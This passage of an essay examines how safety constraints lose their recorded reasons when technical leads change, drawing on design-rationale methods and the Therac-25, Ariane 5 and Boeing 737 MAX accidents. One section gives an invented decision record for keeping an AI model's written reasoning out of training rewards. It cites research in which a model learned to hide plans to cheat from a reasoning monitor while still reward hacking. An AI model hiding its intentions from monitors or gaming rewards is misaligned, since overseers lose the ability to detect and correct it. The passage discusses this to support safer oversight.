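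This is a reason to welcome a new lead who asks why the old rules exist. But March assumed that the organisation could tell which employees had more accurate beliefs, and in safety work that can take years. An engineer who thinks a seal is dangerous and one who thinks it is safe may see the same run of successful launches. Newcomers in March's model also changed the organisation's code only gradually, whereas a new technical lead may be able to rewrite it in the first week.

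In Kathleen Carley's 1992 simulations, teams learned better than hierarchies but suffered more from high turnover. These results also depend on feedback. The simulated employees work through a series of similar problems. Each sees part of the information, makes a recommendation, and learns from the results. Managers in the hierarchy also learn from their subordinates' recommendations, so they hold some of the organisation's experience too. The model therefore fits work where the right answer soon becomes known, such as sorting radar contacts, better than it fits decisions about an accident that might happen once in thirty years.

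Neither simulation shows how much turnover a real organisation can tolerate. Aircraft carriers regularly replace much of their crew, and the Navy's accident record improved anyway.

### Changes of leader and accidents

Most of the measurements so far concern hours of labour or whether a project stayed active, and neither measures safety. Thompson found that at Calship, a yard that built Liberty ships, output per worker rose while quality fell. He measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the lives of its crew. The version that Thompson (2001) published under the same title concludes that part of the measured productivity gain came at the expense of quality. A yard that built ships faster but less soundly would appear on the learning curve to have gained knowledge.

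It is harder to measure how a change of leader affects safety, because serious accidents are rare and each organisation has few leaders. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year, and a new manager doubles that risk in their first year. Among 100 plants that changed managers, we would expect two accidents instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect would only begin to stand out after something like 1,000 changes of manager, with 20 expected accidents instead of 10.

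Nursing homes are easier to study because there are thousands of them and inspectors regularly record harm to residents. In 2001 Nicholas Castle reported that American nursing homes with more turnover among their administrators tended to have more residents with pressure ulcers, sores that develop when carers do not move an immobile patient often enough. This evidence is much more relevant to how a change of technical lead affects safety than shipbuilding hours are, though running a nursing home involves fewer technical design choices than leading an engineering project.

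Castle's result is an association, so the departures may not have caused the sores. A shortage of nurses could both harm residents and drive administrators away, or owners may dismiss an administrator because care was already bad. If they do so after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably look better even if the successor changes nothing, because the bad year was partly due to bad luck.

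Comparing the same organisation before and after a change of leader removes some of these differences, but it does not separate the new leader's effect from that of a budget cut made at the same time. Timing is another difficulty. If leaders affect safety mainly through supervisors and workers, as the earlier study of 54 organisations suggests, the effects may appear only after the new lead has been there for several years or has left.

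Departures caused by sudden illness or the end of a fixed term would give better evidence, because their timing depends less on the condition of the plant. Researchers could compare safety after these departures with safety after resignations and dismissals. If it got worse only after resignations and dismissals, the trouble probably began before the leader left.

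## Writing down the reasons for a constraint

A successor who finds a rule without its reason can either obey it blindly or guess its purpose. The obvious remedy is to write the reason down, and designers have been inventing methods for this since 1970. Most come from planning and software, but a technical lead can use them for safety constraints too.

### Methods

The oldest is the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), which Kunz and Rittel proposed in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970) for planning and political decisions. Someone raises an issue as a question. Others respond with positions, which are possible answers, and give arguments for or against each one. Any issue, position or argument can lead to a new issue, so the record grows into a network.

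Stumpf (1997), in *Argumentation-based Design Rationale*, tried this out on a beach house that the computer scientist Fred Brooks began in 1974. Brooks had written down his reasons as he went. The first issue was how to use the sea breeze. That led to the question of how to keep the house open to it, which raised the problem of keeping out moisture and salt spray.

The questions, options and criteria notation (QOC), which Allan MacLean and colleagues developed around 1990, makes designers compare alternatives more systematically. They write a question, list several options, and link each option to the criteria it satisfies or fails. For the beach house's windows, the criteria included how wide they opened, how much breeze they caught and whether steel parts would corrode. IBIS has no separate place for criteria, so readers must infer the designer's priorities from the arguments. QOC shows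 those priorities clearly but doesn't record how the discussion unfolded.

Software teams now often use something simpler, the architecture decision record, which is a short text file stored next to the code. Nygard (2011) proposed it in *Documenting Architecture Decisions*, arguing that nobody keeps large documents up to date, while small ones at least have a chance. arc42, a documentation guide for software architects, lists the record's parts as a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. A team that changes a decision marks the old record as superseded and can point to the new one. *Architecture Decision Record*, on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends keeping each record to about a page and suggests using them outside software too.

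Runde and Keeling, two engineers at IBM, described the sort of problem that leads teams to adopt these records. Runde spent his first two months there reading requirements and chasing people by chat, email and phone to find out what the team could and couldn't build.

Nancy Leveson's intent specifications cover a whole system instead of one decision at a time. The top levels contain the system's goals and safety constraints. Lower levels set out the principles behind the design, the behaviour required of each part, and finally the hardware and code. Engineers can follow links between the levels up from a component to learn why it exists, or down from a constraint to see what enforces it.

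Leveson's specification of TCAS, the system that warns pilots of an impending collision, lists assumptions beside the requirements that depend on them. One requirement is to protect aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots, and the stated assumption is that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots. If an airline bought a faster plane, its engineers would know which requirement to revisit.

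A safety case starts from the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Its writers divide this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result. Goal Structuring Notation, a common diagram format for safety cases, has a separate symbol for assumptions, so a reviewer can check whether each one still holds.

People can write a safety case without thinking hard about safety. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the design flaws responsible. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

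### A worked example

Suppose an AI laboratory trains a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A second program, the monitor, reads this reasoning and alerts staff when the model seems to be planning to cheat on a task. The technical lead forbids anyone to use the reasoning as a training reward, meaning that the model never earns or loses points for what it writes there. An invented decision record might look like this:

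| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Keep written reasoning out of training rewards |
| Status | Accepted |
| Context | The monitor depends on the model's reasoning to detect cheating that its answers do not reveal. |
| Decision | No person or program that sets a training reward may see the reasoning. Rewards depend only on answers and actions. |
| Alternatives rejected | Penalise reasoning about cheating: reports would fall quickly, but the model might learn to cheat without mentioning it. Reward clear reasoning: easier to read, but the model might learn to write what graders like. |
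| Assumption | The reasoning reveals enough about the model's plans for the monitor to catch most cheating. |
| Consequences | Some reasoning stays rambling and hard to read, and the laboratory gives up a quick way to train against bad plans. |
| Retire when | The monitor catches under 20% of planted cases in two successive models trained under this rule, or a method that does not use the reasoning catches at least as many cases as the monitor. |
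| Owner | The head of monitoring, whoever holds the post, who checks the assumption before each new model is trained. |

Nygard's format has no separate fields for the alternatives, assumption, retirement condition or owner. A writer could put some of them under "context", but separate fields make it harder to forget them.

The first rejected alternative may be the most useful entry for a new lead. Someone who sees a model planning to cheat will naturally want to penalise the plan, and alerts will probably fall, so the change will look like a success. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) and found that, under strong pressure not to reveal such plans, a model learned to hide its intentions in its reasoning while continuing to cheat. A successor who knows this will not take fewer alerts as proof that the cheating has stopped.

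The retirement condition also needs careful wording. Without the phrase "trained under this rule", a lead could ruin the monitor's accuracy by breaking the rule, then cite the poor results as grounds for dropping the rule. The 20% threshold is a guess, and an honest record would label it as one. Otherwise a successor may think it came from a careful study.

Naming a post as the owner keeps the duty in place when the person holding that post resigns. The new lead can still overrule the owner or abolish the post. The record only makes it more likely that the new lead will know the reasons for the constraint before reversing it.

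### Trials

*Design rationale* (2008), a survey of research on these methods, found that after more than 30 years of work in the field, many projects, perhaps most, had received little or no empirical evaluation.

*A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale* (Conklin and Yakemovic, 1991) describes an early field trial at NCR, a company that made computers and cash registers. A software team there recorded its decisions in IBIS form, using ordinary indented text. When the team converted the text to a graphical version, it found eleven design errors. Conklin and Yakemovic estimated that finding them early saved three to six times what the work had cost.

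That estimate depends on what the errors would have cost later, which nobody could observe. Conklin also had a stake in the method because he had helped create gIBIS, the graphical tool. *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005), co-written by Conklin, later called the tool's industrial trial a limited success. The benefit at NCR went to the people building the system at the time, but a technical lead's successor needs records that are useful to people who weren't there.

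Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, tested something closer to that. Mechanical designers had to reuse an earlier design with the help of documents that described the solution and the reasons for it. Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, report that the documents answered 41% of the designers' questions. The unanswered questions included some about how the device carried out its functions. Accounts of the experiment disagree about the 41%, and on another reading it covers only the questions about reasons. On either reading, the documents lacked much of the information the designers needed.

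Sutcliffe and Ryan ran their own test of QOC on a safety problem. They spent 20 minutes teaching it to about a dozen software designers from one company, then gave them 15 minutes to work on a device for handling a gas jet without causing an explosion. The designers considered hardware interlocks, software control and a mixture of both. About 31% of what they said concerned the notation itself, including arguments over whether something was an option or a criterion, while 24% concerned the alternative designs. The designers wrote down "reliable" as a criterion but ran out of time before linking it to any option.

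Eight months later, none of the designers had used QOC again. Five of the seven who replied cited a lack of opportunity, since they mostly modified existing software, and two considered the method inappropriate. Managers had not encouraged them to use it. The designers had so little training and time that the experiment is a weak test of what practised users could do, but it shows how easily a notation can distract people from a hazard.

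Davide Falessi and colleagues got better results from controlled experiments with students. In *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (2006), 50 master's students made design decisions after the requirements changed. Those with access to documented reasons made significantly better decisions, both alone and in teams, and did not take longer. This is encouraging for successors, who also have to revise other people's decisions. But the researchers chose the task and gave the students suitable records for it, whereas a new lead may have to search years of files without knowing whether they contain the answer.

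Falessi and another group of colleagues later asked how much a team needs to write. *The Value of Design Rationale Information* (2013) reports two experiments with 75 master's students in total. The value of a piece of information depended on its type, such as an assumption or a related requirement, and on the reader's task. Keeping only the items that readers needed at least half the time cut the documentation roughly in half.

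For safety, that rule could remove the wrong half of the record. Most successors will never need to know why a cooling test lasts eight hours, because they will never think of shortening it, but one who does will need the recorded reason. A project could reasonably use Falessi's method for ordinary design choices and keep fuller records for constraints whose removal could kill someone.

### Why records fail

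For *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre, in a department that supports about 15 missions. Two of the ten were co-authors of the study. Six described losing knowledge about past failures because people joined and left so often. One had started under a senior colleague who then left, and recalled that "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds".

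These interviews were about lessons from failures, which overlap only partly with the reasons for design decisions. But a past failure is often the reason for a safety rule, and recording the two raises similar problems. The researchers also interviewed five people at four other organisations, in defence, healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry, and heard much the same complaints.

All ten engineers at the space centre blamed a lack of time. Some pointed out that a project's funding usually ends before anyone writes up its lessons. Writing down reasons also takes more effort than it seems to. Buckingham Shum and colleagues describe four tasks that designers using QOC must do while still solving the problem: separating ideas that came up together, classifying each one, giving it a short name, and linking it to the others. They add that nobody can expect a designer to do this well just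 for the possible benefit of an unknown future reader. Their solution is to map the argument during the meeting, when it can also benefit the writers by helping participants understand each other.

The centre's engineers also rarely read what colleagues had written. Its software guideline ran to 150 or 200 pages, and even people who knew about the lessons-learned wiki had trouble finding anything in it. The most senior engineer mentioned questionnaires meant to help teams learn from failures, but none of the other nine did. Instead, colleagues knocked on the senior engineer's door. Once, a project manager rang, crying, because a satellite would not start. The engineer recognised the fault at once, because a fix had existed for three months. A good record would not have helped that project much unless someone had known to look for it.

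Even records that people read may be out of date, and an outdated reason can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose an engineer records that a reactor's temperature limit protects a certain seal. Years later, engineers replace the seal with a tougher one, and the new lead raises the limit. If a newer pipe also depends on the old limit, the outdated explanation makes a dangerous change look well informed. The record's owner might catch this by reviewing it whenever the plant changes, but only if somebody tells them about the pipe.

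Writers also leave out what seems obvious to them. A team in a town that has never had a water shortage may not think of a steady water supply as an assumption. Sometimes the reason is missing from the place where the next engineer will look. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket's source code contained no justification for a decision that destroyed the rocket on its first flight. The US Navy tries to prevent such gaps by recording the reasons for its technical requirements.

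Written records can also omit disagreements. Stumpf cites a 1988 report by Conklin and Begeman that gIBIS users often discussed and structured uncontroversial items more thoroughly than the important, controversial ones. A successor would probably benefit most from a record of the hard arguments, since those are most likely to start again after the lead has gone.

### Can documents carry a program's theory?

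The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that better documents could solve the problem. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers build a theory of their program, meaning an understanding that lets them explain it, justify each part and respond sensibly to requests for change. He saw the code and documents as products of this theory and thought no document could contain all of it.

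Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group wanted to adapt it to a modestly extended version of the same programming language and a different computer. They had the full code, extensive written discussion of the design, and advice from the original group. Even so, they several times overlooked facilities the compiler already had and proposed patches that would have ruined its structure. The original programmers saw this immediately and suggested simple alternatives within the existing design. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without their guidance, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it ineffective.

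Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He thought a new team could not revive the theory from documents alone, and would often do better to discard the old code and solve the problem again.

David Parnas and Paul Clements were more hopeful than Naur in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986). They accepted that no one designs software by reasoning neatly from requirements to finished code. Customers don't know exactly what they want, some facts emerge only during the work, and people make mistakes. They still advised designers to write the documents that an ideal process would have produced, and to correct them whenever the design changed. Mathematicians do something similar when they publish a clean proof without the false starts that led to it.

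Their idealised account still includes the alternatives that the designers rejected, with the reasons. They expected the people maintaining the software years later to ask many of the same questions as the designers.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for a safety constraint than for a whole program. Naur's second group failed at the demanding task of extending a design in the spirit of its makers. Someone considering removing a water interlock needs to know much less, and a paragraph about the hazard may be enough to stop them. But if the plant switches to a chemical that the old lead never considered, the successor has to work out what that lead's approach to risk implies for a new case. That requires something much closer to Naur's theory, and a long overlap with the departing lead would probably help more than additional documentation.

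In safety work, an idealised rationale written afterwards can make a limit look better founded than it is, for example when the real reason for the limit was that the team had run out of money for tests. Designers can leave out false starts without much harm, as Parnas and Clements recommended, but they should keep the guesses and label them as guesses.

### Published reasons at AI companies

Two leading AI companies now publish long explanations of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. It sets out rules and defaults, ranks instructions by authority, and gives worked examples with explanations. Under the 2025 versions, a model's full written reasoning is not shown to users because it may contain content that breaks the Spec's principles and because it could help competitors. A new technical lead who wanted to reveal the reasoning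 would therefore know that solving the first problem would leave the commercial objection in place.

Anthropic took the idea further in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Its 2023 constitution was mainly a list of principles. The new one explains most of its requests at length, on the theory that a model that understands the reasons will handle unforeseen cases better than one that only has rules. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone create weapons capable of causing mass casualties.

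In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. The company's reason is that its training methods are imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct this. It expects to give models more autonomy as trust grows. Much like the invented decision record, this reasoning includes a constraint, an assumption behind it and a direction for future change. It does not include a test for when there is enough trust, which leaves a later lead a great deal of discretion.

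Because both documents are public, outsiders can compare versions and ask about a reason that has disappeared. However, a company may leave reasons out of a public document if they would embarrass it or help a competitor.

The two documents mainly concern what a model should do, and they cover much less of what the company may do while building it. A new head of training could study either one closely without learning why the company set a particular test threshold, what alternatives it rejected, or who may change the threshold. The company needs to record this information separately.

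### When AI agents write the code

Naur assumed that at least the original programmers understood their program. When AI agents write most of the code, there may be nobody who does. An engineer can ask for a feature, run the tests and accept the result without learning why the agent chose one design over another, so a team can lack the reasons for a design even if nobody has left.

AI also makes records much easier to write, which removes the most common excuse for not having them. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025), Xiyu Zhou and colleagues asked five language models to give the reasons for decisions about 100 real design problems from programmers' online discussions. The models reproduced between 63% and 72% of the arguments that human experts had given. Only about 27% of the models' arguments matched the experts', but roughly two-thirds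 of the additional ones were still helpful, and between 1.6% and 3.2% of them were potentially misleading.

These results are good for a tool that helps people think about a design, but less reassuring for a successor who wants to know why a constraint exists, because a sensible argument for a decision may not be the team's actual reason for it. A model might explain a pause in a machine's software as a way to save power, when an engineer had added it to let a valve close. A later team with plenty of power would then seem to have a good reason to delete it. Teams can reduce this risk by having the agent write down its reasons when it makes a change, and by labeling any explanation reconstructed later. Even an explanation written at the time may not reflect what led the agent to its choice.

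The records could also become easier to find and read. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues suggest a chatbot that would search an organisation's past failures and give engineers advice on their current task. They warn that it would have to fit into the way engineers already work, because the centre's wiki and questionnaires had gone largely unused.

Many developers already keep a file of standing instructions in their project, which a coding agent loads before it starts work. Worawalan Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 2,303 of these files in *Agent READMEs* (2025) and found that developers updated them often, in small steps. About 70% of the files covered implementation details and 62% covered how to build and run the software, but only 14.5% included anything about security. An agent asked to make a slow program faster may therefore know how to run it without knowing which of the slow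 steps is a safeguard.

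## When later teams remove a safeguard without knowing its purpose

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a fence across a road. An eager reformer says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A wiser one tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he can explain its use. This argument is now called Chesterton's fence. Applied to a project's safety rules, it means that a later team may remove a rule only after learning its purpose.

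Chesterton's argument assumes that the builder had a reason, but that reason may have been bad. The precise machining of laser electrodes, for example, turned out to be unnecessary. A newcomer could search for years for a good reason behind such a rule and, on a strict reading of Chesterton, could never drop it. The least justified rules would then be the hardest to remove. A sound rule would also become permanent if everyone who understood it had left, even after the danger had passed.

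The Therac-25 radiation machine, the Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 MAX are standard examples of engineers reusing a design without the conditions that had made it safe. It is only partly true, though often said, that these engineers removed safeguards without knowing their purpose.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, made the Therac-25 to treat cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

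The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a cone-shaped filter then evened out and greatly weakened the X-rays. This electron beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. The target and filter sat on a turntable, along with the magnets that spread the weaker beam during electron treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

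Manufacturers traditionally prevented this with electromechanical interlocks, which kept the beam off unless the turntable was in place. AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, had interlocks and also separate circuits that monitored the beam. AECL and a French company, CGR, had developed it by adding a computer to an older CGR machine that could already run without one, so the computer only made it more convenient to use.

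AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and began selling it in late 1982, the year after its agreement with CGR lapsed. It decided not to duplicate all the older hardware protections and relied on software for more of the checking. A single programmer wrote this software over several years, building on code from a machine older than the Therac-20, and AECL also borrowed some routines from the Therac-20 itself.

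AECL knew that the interlocks protected against a dangerous turntable position, so it gave the Therac-25 software checks of that position. But it didn't know that the Therac-20's hardware had also kept a fault in the software from being noticed.

That fault injured a patient in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then went back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if an operator finished a correction within that time, part of the program did not register it. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The doctors had prescribed 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose, and later simulations suggested the patient received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient,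 who also died.

Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the same problem. At first he couldn't reproduce it. Then he noticed that his machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. The students edited the settings in unusual ways, some of which triggered the fault. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault did no harm beyond blowing a fuse.

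AECL was poorly prepared to notice this. Its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained any Therac-20 routines. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

Chesterton's question would therefore probably not have saved the patients. An AECL engineer could have correctly answered that the interlocks kept the beam off when the turntable was out of position, and added that software could do the same job. The engineer would have had to ask what the interlocks had actually been stopping to discover the danger. Like the impurity in Fogbank, the interlocks did useful work that nobody had noticed, although in their case the blown fuses were a clue.

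Leveson and Turner do not describe any change of technical lead. The programmer left AECL in 1986, more than three years after the machine went on sale, so this departure cannot explain the missing interlocks. It did leave a gap in what the company could tell others, as no AECL employee questioned by lawyers in one of the lawsuits could provide any information about the programmer's education or experience. The more important handover was between companies, since CGR's staff had adapted the Therac-20's software to handle both kinds of treatment before AECL borrowed from it.

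Ignorance also doesn't explain how AECL responded to warnings. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant hired by the clinic recommended a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL instead changed how the machine read its position switches, claimed this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, and did not install the device. When a clinic in Vancouver added its own hardware interlock, AECL called it redundant. The company did not announce an independent turntable check until February 1987, after the sixth overdose.

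The role of cost in the original decision is less clear. Leveson and Turner observe that companies were increasingly deciding hardware backups weren't worth the expense, or trusting software more than hardware, but they could not establish which mattered more at AECL. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and managed its software.

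### Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was in software that was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The software was part of the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. It calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which cannot exceed 32,767. A larger value would cause an error, and the specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any error.

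Engineers had looked for variables that could cause this kind of error, found seven, and protected four of them. They did not protect all seven because the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the computer. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was wrong for the horizontal bias on Ariane 5, which follows a different early flight path and builds up much more horizontal speed than Ariane 4.

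The Ariane 5 project inherited software that was safe only on a rocket that flew much like Ariane 4, though this condition was unstated. Nobody removed a safeguard, but the project put the software, almost unchanged, on a rocket that did not meet the condition.

The calculation that failed was part of a function that aligned the sensors on the ground and wasn't needed in flight. More than ten years earlier, engineers had arranged for this function to keep running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could resume without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The feature had proved useful once, in 1989.

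Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the function, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. The board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change something that worked unless they had to. So the function was still running when the horizontal bias grew too large. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit, which ran identical software, followed within a fraction of a second.

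This counts against using Chesterton's fence as a reason to leave old things alone. Deleting the function would have saved the rocket, even if nobody had asked what it was for. By asking, an engineer would have learned that the reason no longer applied and could have removed the function with more confidence.

There was a reason for leaving the variables unprotected, but the board found no reference to it in the source code itself. The project's partners had agreed on the assumption at several contractual levels, yet among so many documents it was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers. A decision record next to the conversion, stating the highest speed it could handle, would have given those reviewers something to check. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no instruction to test against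 it.

Testing might have caught the error even without the missing explanation. The project originally planned to include the real units in full-flight simulations but reversed this decision in 1992. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board considered the arguments for the reversal technically valid, but saw a definite risk in treating the units' earlier use on Ariane 4 as proof that they would work. It concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault.

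The board blamed the partners' joint decisions and reviews that missed the problem, not a change of technical lead. A later project had inherited its design from an earlier one. There is no sign that anyone knew the value could grow too large and accepted the risk, so ignorance explains most of this failure. Keeping the software common and leaving the units out of the simulations may also have saved money, but the board was asked to find technical causes, so its report is a poor guide to budget pressure.

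### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing responded to a more efficient Airbus by putting larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines sat further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When sensor readings indicated a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

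Boeing already had a version of MCAS on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) says the tanker's version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Its power was limited, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

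The original MAX version was also restricted. It could act only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the load on the aircraft during a sharp manoeuvre) passed set levels, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the old one. Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In the version that went into service, a false reading from that one sensor was enough to activate MCAS, so the G-force condition no longer protected against a bad sensor.

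In October 2018 a faulty reading caused MCAS to activate more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019, killing 157.

No technical lead had changed. Michael Teal was the chief project engineer from August 2011 to March 2017, and Keith Leverkuhn ran the programme from April 2013 to April 2018. Both approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. The committee concluded that Teal did so without fully understanding MCAS, so a lead can evidently lose track of what makes a design safe even if no one leaves.

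Indonesia's investigators also found that the redesign let the stabiliser move much further than the original safety assessment had specified, and they thought MCAS should have had a fail-safe design with redundancy (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). They found that Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction too mild to need its more rigorous analysis, and had wrongly assumed that crews would respond correctly within three seconds (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). Because of this rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement at low speed in a simulator, or examine the effects of repeated mistaken MCAS activations (AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

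The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, knew even less. A joint review by several countries' aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. About three hours after Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, the 737's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who had not heard about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the technical pilot had heard about it.

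Boeing had much of the crucial information. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents for years but never gave it to the FAA. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble. The following June another asked what would happen if the readings were faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. At a meeting a week later, employees decided that the possibility did not require a redesign. Boeing has since defended this decision by pointing out that its experts and pilots expected crews to manage with well-understood procedures.

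Money partly explains why the information was shared so poorly. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have been expensive for airlines. In 2013 a group of employees warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", and planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system. The US transportation department's inspector general later found that the FAA had not examined MCAS in more detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only under limited conditions.

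Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says it repeatedly told regulators about the system by name and called it new. The committee, whose Democratic staff produced the report, accepts that Boeing disclosed the system but argues that the company played down its importance. The 2013 emails support the committee on this point. Part of the FAA's ignorance therefore resulted from Boeing's effort to keep costs down, so it is misleading to treat the two as separate causes.

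### Would knowing the reason have changed the decision?

We can roughly judge how much ignorance mattered, compared with cost and schedule, by imagining that the engineers had been told the missing fact while they could still change the design. On Ariane 5, this would almost certainly have saved the rocket. The project could have protected one more variable or switched the alignment function off at lift-off, and the inquiry gives no reason to think that anyone would have resisted either change.

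The Therac-25 is a harder case. If AECL had known about the Chicago fuses, it might have corrected that one fault and still left out the interlocks, leaving patients exposed to other faults. The January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington, came from a different part of the program, where a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass and caused the software to skip a check of the turntable. If the operator pressed a button at exactly that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable out of position. AECL needed to know that its software could fail in ways it had not foreseen, and its reaction to the Hamilton accident suggests that it would have been slow to accept this.

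On the 737 MAX, the missing facts would have helped the FAA more than Boeing. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) attribute the MAX to gradual drift under commercial pressure and say that Boeing's engineers knew the risks. This may be unfair to some of them. The engineer who wrote to a colleague that MCAS would shut down was wrong, but there is no reason to think the engineer was lying. The company, however, had the simulator result, a second sensor on every aircraft and its own tanker as an example of a safer design. It also had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS looking minor, so cost and schedule seem to explain more here than ignorance does.

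None of these cases involved a new technical lead dismantling a predecessor's safeguard, so they cannot show that replacing a lead makes such accidents more likely. They are still relevant because a new lead will also inherit designs whose safety depends on conditions nobody has mentioned.

### Asking what a safeguard has stopped

Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later changes do not undo them by accident. This would have helped with Ariane 5, where the reason existed but was hard to find. It would have helped less with the Therac-25, because AECL could have fully recorded the interlocks' official purpose and still not known about the software fault.

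Before removing an interlock, a team could also log every time it trips and investigate the trips nobody can explain. In Chicago, such a log would have shown a cluster of blown fuses at the start of each new class. A log with no trips is weaker evidence, since an interlock may guard against something that happens once in thirty years.

A safeguard's independence also matters. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Such a backup may look like the old interlock but fail along with the program it is meant to guard against.

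Chesterton put the burden of explanation on the person who wants to remove something. But the Ariane engineers kept an old function, and Boeing's engineers gave an existing one more power. A new lead should also ask for reasons when keeping or extending a design, and especially for the limits within which it was known to work. The Ariane board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operating restrictions. Leveson and Turner make the more general point that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, not of the software itself.

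Some safeguards will remain unexplained after an honest search. How long a team searches should depend on the harm that removing the safeguard could cause. A team that finds an unexplained rule about the layout of test reports might ask around for an afternoon and then drop it. If a team finds an unexplained device that keeps a lethal beam switched off, it should leave the device in place until it has a separate protection that doesn't rely on the same software. It can then disconnect the old device during tests with no patient in the room and check which faults the new protection catches.

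## How accepted risk grows from one manager to the next

A project can also lose its safety margin through drift, in small steps, while everyone on it still knows what the margin is for.

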